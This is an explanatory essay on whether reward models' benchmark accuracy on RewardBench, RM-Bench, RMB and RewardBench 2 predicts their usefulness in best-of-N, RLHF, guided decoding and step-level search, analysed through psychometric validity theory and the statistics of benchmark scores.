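# Does a reward model's benchmark accuracy predict how well it guides search?

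## What reward models are, how they are tested, and what they are used for

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher for better responses. When having people read every response would be too slow or expensive, developers use these scores to pick the best of many candidate answers, to train language models, and to steer a response while a language model is still writing it. Researchers usually compare reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with finished responses. They count how often each reward model gives the better response the higher score.

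Leaderboards rank reward models by these counts. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) listed a reward model called ArmoRM at 89.0 out of 100 and another, FsfairX, at 83.6. For some uses, a team that replaced FsfairX with ArmoRM would be fairly likely to get better answers from its system. How much of the five-point lead carries over to the answers depends on what the team does with the scores.

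The gold reward is the quality that a reward model is meant to estimate. In a chat product, it is the users' judgement of the response. In mathematics, it is whether the answer is correct. In simulations, researchers often use a stronger reward model's scores as the gold reward. Reward models are needed when the gold reward is too hard to obtain for every response.

### Training on preference pairs

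Most reward models begin as language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the usual construction: developers keep the network and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. They then train it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator, human or machine, preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons, connects scores to preferences:

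P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two responses, r(x, a) is the score that the reward model gives to response a, and P is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers a to b. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 2 predicts that a wins 88% of the time, and a lead of 4 predicts 98%. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small, on average, over all the pairs in which a is the preferred response:

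loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other response and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training changes the network mostly through the pairs it scores in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt does not change it. More generally, any quantity that depends only on the prompt can be added to the scores without changing comparisons within a prompt (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026, *Poolwise*). If an answer about tax law scores 3.1 and a poem scores 1.4, that does not mean the tax answer is better, because training did not determine how scores for different prompts compare.

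A reward model that orders responses to the same prompt more accurately can still be worse at selecting training data from a pool of responses to many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched versions of a small reward model on human ratings. One version also learned to match each prompt's average rating. The version without the averages ordered responses within a prompt slightly better, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%. But when each version kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool covering 1,123 prompts, the responses selected by the version without the averages had human ratings 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was modest but appeared with every random seed.

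### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. Three invented pairs show the arithmetic:

| Prompt | Score of preferred response | Score of other response | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain inflation to a child | 2.1 | 0.4 | yes |
| Fix this Python function | 5.3 | 5.2 | yes |
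| Summarise this letter | −1.0 | 0.8 | no |

The reward model scores the better answer higher in two of the three pairs, so its accuracy is 67%. Random guessing would average 50%. The 0.1 lead in the second row counts as much as the 1.7 lead in the first. The weaker Python answer scores higher than the good explanation of inflation, but this doesn't affect accuracy because they answer different prompts.

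*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines accuracy with respect to a distribution of response pairs, a detail that leaderboards tend to obscure. The 67% therefore depends on both the reward model and the pairs, and the same reward model can score quite differently on pairs from another source.

RewardBench made accuracy the standard measure of a reward model. Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on preference data held back from earlier training projects, where disagreement among annotators limited accuracy to roughly 60 to 70%. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt came with a chosen and a rejected response, and where possible the rejected one had a checkable fault, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. Older preference sets also counted toward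 the total score, at half weight. The team ran more than 80 models through the same code and published the ranking. Later benchmarks largely kept accuracy as the measure, including *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which mostly tests whether a reward model can find the one correct response among four.

### Where developers still use learned scores

Automatic checks have replaced reward models for some tasks. A program can often compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run code on test cases, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes training against such checks as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. Reward models are still used for open-ended requests, where no program can determine which answer is better.

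Developers disagree about what form these scores should take. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes combining fixed rules, reward models that score a whole outcome, and generative reward models, which are language models prompted or trained to assess a response. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes dropping conventional scalar reward models and having the language model in training grade responses against rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria. A rubric-guided grade is still a learned estimate of quality, so developers still have to decide whether to trust it. Malik and colleagues rank scalar reward models and language-model graders in one table.

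### Four uses of the score

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. A language model, called the policy, writes N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Only the top-ranked response matters, so success at best-of-N differs from accuracy over all pairs. With N = 16, there are 120 pairs. A reward model that swaps the best two responses and orders everything else correctly gets 119 pairs right, over 99%, but returns the second-best response. One that puts the best response first and reverses all the others gets 15 pairs right, or 12.5%, but returns the best response. Real reward models fall between these extremes. A larger N also gives the search more chances to find a bad response that the reward model scores too highly, which is one cause of overoptimization, the point at which a higher score means a lower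 gold reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores change the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Then the cycle repeats with the altered policy. The standard objective has two parts:

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over responses y from the current policy π, and π₀ is the starting policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses from the current policy. Suppose only two responses were possible, the starting policy gave each a probability of 0.5, and training shifted these to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence would then be 0.37, compared with 0 if nothing had shifted. People loosely call it a distance, but swapping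 the two policies gives a different value, 0.51. The number λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift. Lambert notes that many developers switch the penalty off when the reward is an automatic correctness check, but with a learned reward model it remains the usual safeguard against overoptimization.

The algorithms differ mainly in how they turn scores into a training signal. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward still to come at each token, reinforces whatever does better than predicted, and limits the size of each update. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no second network. It samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the average of the others, so scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 give the first response a signal of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group,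 which gives the first response +0.3, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns that into about +1.3. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt changes neither the RLOO nor the GRPO signal, just as it leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but both signals depend on the spacing between scores. Scores of 0.7, 0.69, 0.68 and 0.1 would keep the same order and pairwise accuracy, but the training signal would mostly push the last response down.

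Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A reward model can still be used beforehand to label which of two newly generated responses is preferred. A policy trained with DPO also defines its own reward, based on how much more probable a response is under that policy than under the starting policy. Lambert and colleagues ranked such policies on RewardBench alongside ordinary reward models.

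Guided decoding uses the reward model while the response is being generated. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, groups it with best-of-N as a method that improves outputs without retraining the policy. In a typical version, the system takes the ten most probable next tokens, appends each to the text so far, scores the ten resulting prefixes (unfinished responses), and continues with the token that has the best combination of probability and score. A response of 200 tokens therefore requires 2,000 scores, nearly all of them for unfinished text. For example, the prefix "The capital of Australia is" contains no mistake but doesn't yet give an answer. To choose between prefixes, the search needs an estimate of how good the finished responses will be. A value function provides this estimate, but a reward model trained only on complete responses hasn't been trained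 to do so.

Step-level search builds a solution one step at a time, usually on reasoning problems. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and developers train it on labels that mark individual steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. In beam search, the system might keep four partial solutions, sample four next steps for each, score the sixteen results, keep the best four and repeat until the solutions are complete. Beam search cannot recover a partial solution it has dropped, although tree search can return to a branch it set aside. The PRM therefore needs to give high scores to promising partial solutions. Lambert points out that step labels mark whether a step is correct, which does not necessarily mean that the solution is on the right path. For example, an accurate restatement of the problem is a correct step even if it does not help solve the problem.

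### Search heuristics and the gap in the test

In route-finding, this kind of score is called a search heuristic. It is used to decide which candidates to keep, extend or reinforce before the true outcome is known. A navigation program looking for the shortest road to a port cannot try every road, so at each junction it estimates the remaining distance, often as a straight line on the map, and explores the most promising road first. Suppose one road leads to a town that is 40 km from the port in a straight line but 120 km by road, because it is on the wrong side of an estuary. Another road leads to a town that is 60 km away in a straight line and 65 km by road. The straight-line estimate favours the first town, although the second is closer by road. An odometer would rank any two completed trips correctly, but it couldn't help the program choose a road at the junction because it doesn't estimate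 the distance that remains.

Reward models serve as heuristics in search, but the usual benchmark tests how well they judge finished text. Each benchmark item consists of two or four complete texts, usually written by models other than the one being guided. Some chat pairs in RewardBench compare a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and RewardBench 2 draws its responses from 20 different models and from people. Best-of-N comes closest to these conditions because its candidates are complete, although they all come from one policy and may differ much less from each other. In RLHF, each update moves the policy's responses further from those in the benchmark. Razin and colleagues observe that the reward model in RLHF scores only responses from the current policy, so its accuracy on other models' texts may mislead. Guided decoding and step-level search depend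 on scores for unfinished text, which these benchmarks don't test.

Malik and colleagues designed their benchmark to predict downstream results, and they report that its scores correlate strongly with best-of-N performance. They are more cautious about RLHF, where results can drop sharply if the reward model and the policy come from different base models. Choosing the top-ranked reward model therefore does not ensure a good policy after training.

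## Stating the claim that a benchmark score has to support

A team that picks a reward model because it leads a leaderboard relies on an argument that it rarely writes down, which goes from a count of correctly ordered pairs to a decision about a training run. Schools and employers have long relied on similar arguments, such as when an admissions office uses a student's test answers to decide whether to admit them. Psychometrics, the theory of psychological and educational testing, studies when that step is justified, and its central concept is validity.

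Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. This is, in substance, the definition in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME). The associations reject the phrase "the validity of the test" because the same scores can support one use and not another. By that rule, "RewardBench is valid" is too vague to check, but "the reward model with the higher RewardBench score will give us a better policy after PPO" is specific enough.

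A benchmark measures a reward model's accuracy, and in use the reward model scores a policy's responses. Two claims therefore need to be validated: that the reward model's scores reflect the quality of the responses, and that its benchmark accuracy reflects how well it will guide a search. Anyone who chooses a reward model from a leaderboard relies on the second claim.

### How validity became an argument

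In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association divided validity into four kinds. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained the newest, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. To establish predictive or concurrent validity, a researcher compares test scores with a criterion, the outcome the researcher cares about. To establish content validity, the researcher shows that the test items fairly sample a domain. Construct validity matters when no available outcome fully captures the quality of interest, such as anxiety or creativity. Psychologists call such a quality a construct.

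Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but it is weak evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. They then added more imaginary results to form a pattern that anxiety explains and ambition doesn't: the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

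Forty years later, Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued against treating the kinds of validity as separate and interchangeable, because a tester could then supply only the easiest kind. He brought content, criteria and the consequences of testing together under construct validity, and named two threats that affect every test. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of what it should cover. A reward benchmark without long conversations has this fault if the product is a chatbot. Construct-irrelevant variance means something the test isn't meant to measure affects the scores, for example when a reward model picks the better response only because it is longer.

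Whether a preference for length is extraneous depends on the claim. Messick gives the example of a knowledge test with difficult wording, which gives poor readers marks that are too low. But if the test is used to predict performance in a job that requires reading, the difficult wording may help. Similarly, a reward model's preference for long answers may help to predict users' ratings if users like long answers, but it is a defect if the team wants to know whether the model can recognize a correct answer.

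Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this approach into a procedure. The tester first writes out every inference between the observed performance and the final decision, then looks for evidence for each. Messick describes how Kane applied the procedure to a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and found that using the test this way depends on seven assumptions.

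Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object that this tradition confuses validity with the evidence for it. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer would meet this condition even if nobody had ever argued that it was valid. By the same reasoning, no set of correlations could make a benchmark a valid measure of "preference quality" if no single such attribute exists. Shepard (2016) defends the definition in the Standards, arguing that because testers design tests for particular uses, they should validate them for those uses.

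Kane's approach is more helpful for choosing a reward model, because a team could accept that a benchmark measures something real and still not know whether to use the top-scoring model for PPO. But the causal condition suggests a good experiment, in which a researcher plants one factual error in an otherwise unchanged answer and checks whether the reward model's score falls. Correlations across a leaderboard can't isolate the effect of such an error, because better reward models tend to differ from worse ones in many ways at once.

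### Four inferences behind one choice

Kane's framework divides a claim such as "this model leads the benchmark, so use it for PPO on our policy" into four inferences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the framework, describes them as scoring (turning an observation into a score), generalization (treating the score as typical of performance in the test setting), extrapolation (treating the score as a sign of performance in the real world) and implications (acting on the score, here by deciding which reward model to use).

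**Scoring.** The team assumes that each point the leader won reflects a better judgement. For this to hold, the labels must mark the better response, and the benchmark's software must present the text in the format that the reward model expects. An audit could refute the assumption by checking only the pairs on which two reward models disagree, because the other pairs don't affect their order. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the leader gets 890 right and the runner-up 840. They disagree on 130 pairs, of which the leader gets 90 right and the runner-up 40. If the labels are wrong on 25 of the leader's 90, correcting them gives each model 65 and eliminates the lead.

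Some labels are hard to call right or wrong because nobody defined "better". In *Position*, an essay on AI evaluation as social-science measurement, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. They find that machine-learning researchers often skip the explicit definition. Their examples include two benchmarks of stereotyping for which crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype. Annotators asked to pick "the better response" have a similar problem, since one may value brevity and another detail. Pairwise accuracy is a check against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues argue that such checks, which some researchers consider sufficient, test validity only in one very narrow sense.

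**Generalization.** The team assumes that the leader would still lead on a new set of prompts and responses built to the same specification. Whether it would depends partly on how the benchmark's items were chosen. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were readily at hand, while another 27.0% did so in part. It gives the example of reusing problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The numbers in those problems are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so good results on them wouldn't predict performance with larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

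In the **extrapolation** step, the team moves from finished texts, mostly by other models, to a PPO run on its own policy. The team assumes that the leader also orders this policy's responses better than its rivals do, that it keeps doing so as training changes those responses, and that the spacing of its scores gives PPO a useful signal. The most direct evidence against this inference would come from training the same policy twice, once with the leader and once with the runner-up, and finding that people prefer the policy trained with the runner-up. A reversed order on responses sampled from the team's policy before training would be a warning sign that is easier to check for. Most benchmark builders don't provide evidence for this step. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

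The decision inference assumes that using the leader for PPO is better than the alternatives after counting costs and side effects. This may be false even if the forecast is correct. AERA, APA and NCME discuss a school district that screens children with a test of readiness for kindergarten. The test may correctly predict which children will do well there, yet those with low scores might benefit more from attending. Similarly, suppose that answers chosen by best-of-16 beat a reference system 58% of the time with a reward model that scores 80 on the benchmark, and 62% with one that scores 90. After PPO, the figures are 55% and 59%. The benchmark predicts the order of the reward models under both methods, but a team that used it to justify PPO would have picked the worse method. The decision inference would also fail if the runner-up trained an equally good policy with a quarter of the compute.

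Good evidence for one inference doesn't make up for a lack of evidence for another. A team might be 95% confident in scoring, 90% confident in generalization if scoring holds, and 60% confident in extrapolation if both hold. It should then be only about 51% confident that all three inferences leading to the decision hold. The leader could still train the best policy if the argument failed, but only by luck.

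### Five sources of evidence

The Standards group evidence by where it comes from. Each source bears on a reward model in its own way:

| Source of evidence | What it means for a reward model | A result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | The benchmark's prompts and responses resemble those that the reward model will score | The benchmark has single questions, while the product handles long conversations |
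| Response processes | The reward model gives higher scores for the intended reasons | Padding an answer raises its score, and a planted error doesn't lower it |
| Internal structure | The categories fit together in the way that the total score implies | Chat and safety items put the reward models in opposite orders |
| Relations to other variables | Reward models with higher accuracy give better results in the intended search | Accuracy has no relation to the quality of policies after PPO |
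| Consequences | Choosing and developing reward models by this score has the intended effects | Developers raise their scores by imitating the benchmark's format, and policies don't improve |

A benchmark's internal structure, including how it weights its categories, can decide which reward model leads. Suppose model A scores 95 on chat and 75 on safety, and model B scores 80 and 88. With equal weights, A leads by 85 to 84. If safety counts for 60% of the total, B leads by 84.8 to 83. A team whose policy mostly handles sensitive requests has little reason to accept the leaderboard's weights. Messick criticizes Kane's analysis of the algebra test for not examining whether strength in some skills should be allowed to hide weakness in others, as happens with a single total.

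Not every bad consequence is evidence of invalidity. If the top reward model has a licence that forbids commercial use, this affects the decision to use it but not the meaning of its score. Training a reward model on benchmark-like pairs, however, can change what the score means. Cronbach and Meehl recall the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's point that a test remains a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their marks, but is a poor one if coaching improves only the marks. For a reward model, the equivalent of schoolwork is the quality of the answers that the search produces.

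A claim about PPO depends most on evidence of relations to other variables, and the Standards don't require all five sources of evidence for every claim. Evidence on content and response processes is still useful because it costs far less than training runs and can rule out a candidate early. Benchmark papers often offer no validity evidence. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, counting arguments from the benchmark's design as well as measurements. Their percentages are approximate because independent reviewers of the same papers reached only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

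### Why validity for best-of-N does not carry over to RLHF

Evidence about relations to other variables can be concurrent or predictive. In a concurrent study, the researcher collects the test score and the outcome at about the same time. In a predictive study, the outcome comes later. Cronbach and Meehl associate concurrent studies with tests that replace a more laborious measure, as when a multiple-choice spelling test replaces dictation.

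Studies of best-of-N are close to the concurrent design. The reward model and the policy are both fixed, so a researcher can run the benchmark and the best-of-N test at the same time, and a high correlation means that the benchmark can substitute for the test. With RLHF, the outcome doesn't exist until training against the reward model has changed the policy, so predictive evidence requires complete training runs.

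Best-of-N also limits how unusual the chosen responses can be. If the policy writes a certain kind of response once in a million attempts, best-of-16 can return it at most 16 times in a million, however highly the reward model scores it. PPO has no such cap, so if the reward model greatly overrates that kind of response, training can make it common, although the KL penalty discourages this. A flaw that almost never affects best-of-16 could therefore ruin a PPO run. Best-of-N also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which affects the training signal in PPO.

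Some teams may hope to connect the two uses indirectly: the benchmark predicts best-of-N results, and reward models that do well at best-of-N tend to do well in PPO. Correlations don't combine so easily. If A and B correlate at r₁, and B and C at r₂, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in this range:

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If a benchmark correlates 0.7 with best-of-N results, and best-of-N results correlate 0.7 with PPO results, the benchmark's correlation with PPO results can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so it could be zero. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point in response to a proposal that the evidence for an older test could also count for a new test that predicted its scores. They accepted this only when the two tests correlate so highly that they share almost all their reliable variance.

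A team can sometimes borrow evidence from other people's PPO runs. AERA, APA and NCME see a strong case for relying on past studies when they are numerous, resemble the new situation and give consistent results. When past studies are few or the new situation differs markedly, local evidence is more informative. Wallach and colleagues are stricter, and say evaluators should examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

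### Checking the outcome measure

A test's correlation with an outcome is only as good as the measure of that outcome. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test that is checked against a psychiatrist's ratings of "compulsive rigidity". The psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test might then measure rigidity no worse than the psychiatrist's ratings do.

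Teams that use a language model as a judge to compare the policies' answers have the same problem. Suppose the judge and the benchmark's annotators both favour long, confident answers. Reward models with the same bias will score well on the benchmark and produce policies that the judge rates highly. The correlation will then be high, partly because of this shared bias, even if users gain nothing.

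*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) analyses the evaluation of AI agents as a pipeline of automated stages and presents a three-layer model of how validity problems compound. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) sets out to validate a judge, a language model that assesses another model on nine cognitive dimensions. For each dimension, the judge must give six component judgements, excerpts as evidence, its reasoning and a confidence score. The paper starts from the old psychometric lesson that a well-founded concept doesn't guarantee a working instrument. The same scrutiny would suit any judge whose verdicts serve as the outcome for a reward benchmark. A team can begin by having people compare a sample of the same answers, matched for length, and checking whether they prefer the same policy as the judge.

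### Is "preference quality" needed, or is a correlation enough?

Some would use test scores only to make predictions, without claiming that they measure a construct. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. They quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who dismissed claims that a test measures anything beyond its criterion as "pure speculation". A team could follow her approach by training its policy with each of a dozen reward models and recording the benchmark scores and the training results. If the two were highly correlated, the team would choose the reward model with the highest score next time, without having to define a good answer.

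Making a claim about a measurable outcome helps because definitions are hard to agree on. Among the benchmarks that defined what they measure, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, with harmlessness as a typical case. A claim about a measurable outcome also needs less support. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its results are reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, "this reward model will pick better answers from our policy" requires less evidence than "this reward model knows what people prefer".

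A correlation measured in one situation may not hold in another. The psychologists Spiker and McCandless wanted to replace validation with a record of how strongly a test predicts other observed variables. Cronbach and Meehl objected that a counsellor is more likely to be asked for forecasts in situations where nobody knows the correlation, and must then rely on some idea of what the test measures. Suppose a benchmark correlates 0.8 with best-of-16 results for one policy. The leading reward models may be better at finding errors, or they may be better at recognizing the polished style of strong language models, which happens to go with accuracy in this policy's answers. Either explanation fits the correlation. But with a new policy that writes every answer in the same polished style, the leading models should keep their advantage only if they are better at finding errors. If they are recognizing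 style instead, PPO training should also make answers more polished without making them more accurate.

The team can tell these explanations apart by testing the reward models on pairs that match in style but differ in correctness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the general method. Measures of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model, in which a hidden ability accounts for the shared part of the scores:

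score of model i on test j = λⱼ · θᵢ + error

Here θᵢ is the hidden ability of model i, and λⱼ, the loading, is how strongly test j reflects it. If scores and ability are in standard units and the errors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A benchmark with a loading of 0.9 and best-of-N results with a loading of 0.8 would correlate at 0.72. If PPO results had a loading of only 0.3, their correlation with the same benchmark would be 0.27. The benchmark would still measure the ability well, but the ability would have little to do with success in PPO.

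Anastasi's side has the better argument for a team that keeps the same setup. A correlation across complete PPO runs already reflects how the policy drifts during training, and a theory of preference quality would add little to the forecast. But teams replace their policies, and each point in such a correlation requires a full training run. The warning by Malik and colleagues about reward models and policies with different base models shows how a change of policy can undermine an earlier result. After such a change, the team needs some explanation of why the benchmark used to predict the outcome.

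The explanation can be modest. Cronbach and Meehl allow constructs that do little more than summarize observed regularities, if they lead to predictions that could fail. "Preference quality" doesn't easily meet that condition, because almost any result would fit some version of it. "Telling correct from incorrect answers by the same policy" is narrow enough to test. After switching to a new base model, the team can sample answers to problems with known solutions and check whether its reward model still has that ability before starting a PPO run.

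## Reading a benchmark score: what the items test and how precise the number is

A leaderboard score of 84.1 depends on the reward model, who labelled the answers, where the wrong answers came from and how the benchmark's builders averaged the results. A reader who knows these things can judge whether a two-point lead means anything before asking what it predicts.

### Who labels the answers, and where the wrong ones come from

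Developers now often report scores on several benchmarks. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), for example, compares reward models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB and Preference Proxy Evaluations.

RewardBench mostly reuses material from older datasets. Some of its chat pairs match a strong language model's answer against a weak one's. These pairs are easy to make, but a reward model can score well on them by recognizing the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this shortcut by having the same model, GPT-4o, write both answers. For chat prompts, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into a correct answer, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly to get one correct and one incorrect solution, using known answers and unit tests to identify them. Safety is a partial exception, because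 an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

A wrong answer can differ from the correct one by a single word. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer says "entanglement" instead. A reward model called URM gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

Liu and colleagues also wrote every answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three comparisons where both answers have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers the three where the incorrect answer does.

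*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses real users' prompts from 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, with answers from 14 language models of varying strength. GPT-4 listed the key features of a good answer to each prompt, then rated the answers on a five-point scale. The benchmark has over 18,000 pairs of answers whose ratings differed, but not widely. It also has best-of-N lists, on which a reward model gets credit only if it scores the winner above every loser. Because GPT-4's ratings decide which answer counts as better, a reward model can score higher by sharing GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4o, from the same developer, ranked first, and the scores can't show how much of its lead came from shared preferences.

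For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used a different procedure in each of six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What decides which answer is right | Where the wrong answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two language models | Ordinary mistakes, and errors that models made on instruction |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program that checks the constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Ordinary answers that break the constraint |
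| Math | 183 | A majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check | Ordinary wrong solutions |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics, then a manual check | Models that handled the request wrongly, some after a jailbreak prompt |
| Focus | 495 | The way the answers were produced | Answers to a slightly altered question |
| Ties | 102 | A manual check | Wrong answers prepared with AI help |

About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers to choose from.

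This format lowers scores even if the items are no harder. A reward model that beats each of three wrong answers 90% of the time would beat all three about 73% of the time (0.9³) if the comparisons were independent. The actual figure would be somewhat higher, because a right answer that the model scores too low tends to lose to several wrong ones at once. Malik and colleagues found scores about 20 points lower than on RewardBench, and the format could explain much of that drop.

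The Ties domain also checks the spacing of scores, using prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model scores the correct colours between 2.0 and 2.6 and the best wrong answer 0.5. Every correct answer beats every wrong one, and the gap between the groups (1.5) is larger than the spread among the correct answers (0.6), so the reward model earns full credit. If "red" scored 5.0, pairwise accuracy would stay the same, but the spread would grow to 3.0, larger than the gap, and the reward model would lose part of the credit.

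### How much a score would change with other prompts

A benchmark contains a limited sample of the prompts that its builders could have used. The standard error estimates how much an accuracy p, measured on n independent items, would vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 75% on 1,865 items has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 73% to 77%. A score of 40% on the 160 instruction-following items has a standard error of 3.9 points, and its 95% interval extends 7.6 points either way.

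The overall RewardBench 2 score is less precise than a simple average over its 1,865 items would be, because it gives each of the six domains equal weight regardless of size. One instruction-following prompt moves the total by 0.10 points and one Focus prompt by 0.03, so the small domains contribute most of the noise. For the top-ranked model, the standard error of the overall score is about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.7 if every prompt counted equally.

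A large number of comparisons can also make a score look more precise than it is. RM-Bench has nearly 12,000 comparisons but only 1,327 prompts, and a reward model that misses an error in one style will often miss it in the others. RMB draws its 18,000 pairs from about 3,200 prompts. An accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 0.3 points if those pairs were independent and 0.8 points if each prompt provided one independent observation. The true standard error is probably in between.

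Retraining adds variation that the formula leaves out. Two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of training passes scored 72.9 and 71.9. This variation matters to a team that wants to copy a training recipe, but not to one that will use a downloaded reward model unchanged.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose model A gets 1,417 of 1,865 items right and model B gets 1,380, a difference of 2.0 points. If the two had answered separate sets of prompts, the 95% interval for the difference would extend 2.8 points either way, and B might really be better. But both models answered the same prompts, so the uncertainty depends on how often they disagree:

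| Items on which they disagree | Only A right | Only B right | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 112 | 75 | 0.6 to 3.4 points |
| 559 | 298 | 261 | −0.5 to 4.5 points |

A leads by the same amount in both rows, but the lead is clear only in the first. A reader can't tell from two domain averages which row applies, because the averages don't show how often the models disagree or in which domains. Finding out requires the result on each item, which the Stanford AIMS Lab publishes for 188 models on 1,824 of the items from Malik and colleagues. The lab warns that prompt sensitivity and annotator variation are often larger than the differences between models.

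### Wrong and disputed labels

More items reduce sampling error, but they don't correct wrong labels. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the reward model's mistakes, a true accuracy a will appear as:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 10% of labels wrong, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82% and one at 80% would score 74%, so the 10-point difference would shrink to 8. A perfect reward model would score 90%, and any higher score would require matching some of the wrong labels.

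Zhou and colleagues asked three annotators to judge a random sample of 200 pairs. The annotators agreed with RMB's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs, and with RewardBench's labels on 74.8% and 89.1%. With so few pairs, these figures could easily be off by six points or more. A disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong, since annotators typically agree on only 70 to 80% of preference labels and can miss a bug or a false statement.

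The best reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, so they agree with its labels far more often than people agreed with its helpfulness labels. This may be because the models catch errors that people miss, or because they have learned patterns in how the benchmark's builders made the pairs, and accuracy alone can't show which.

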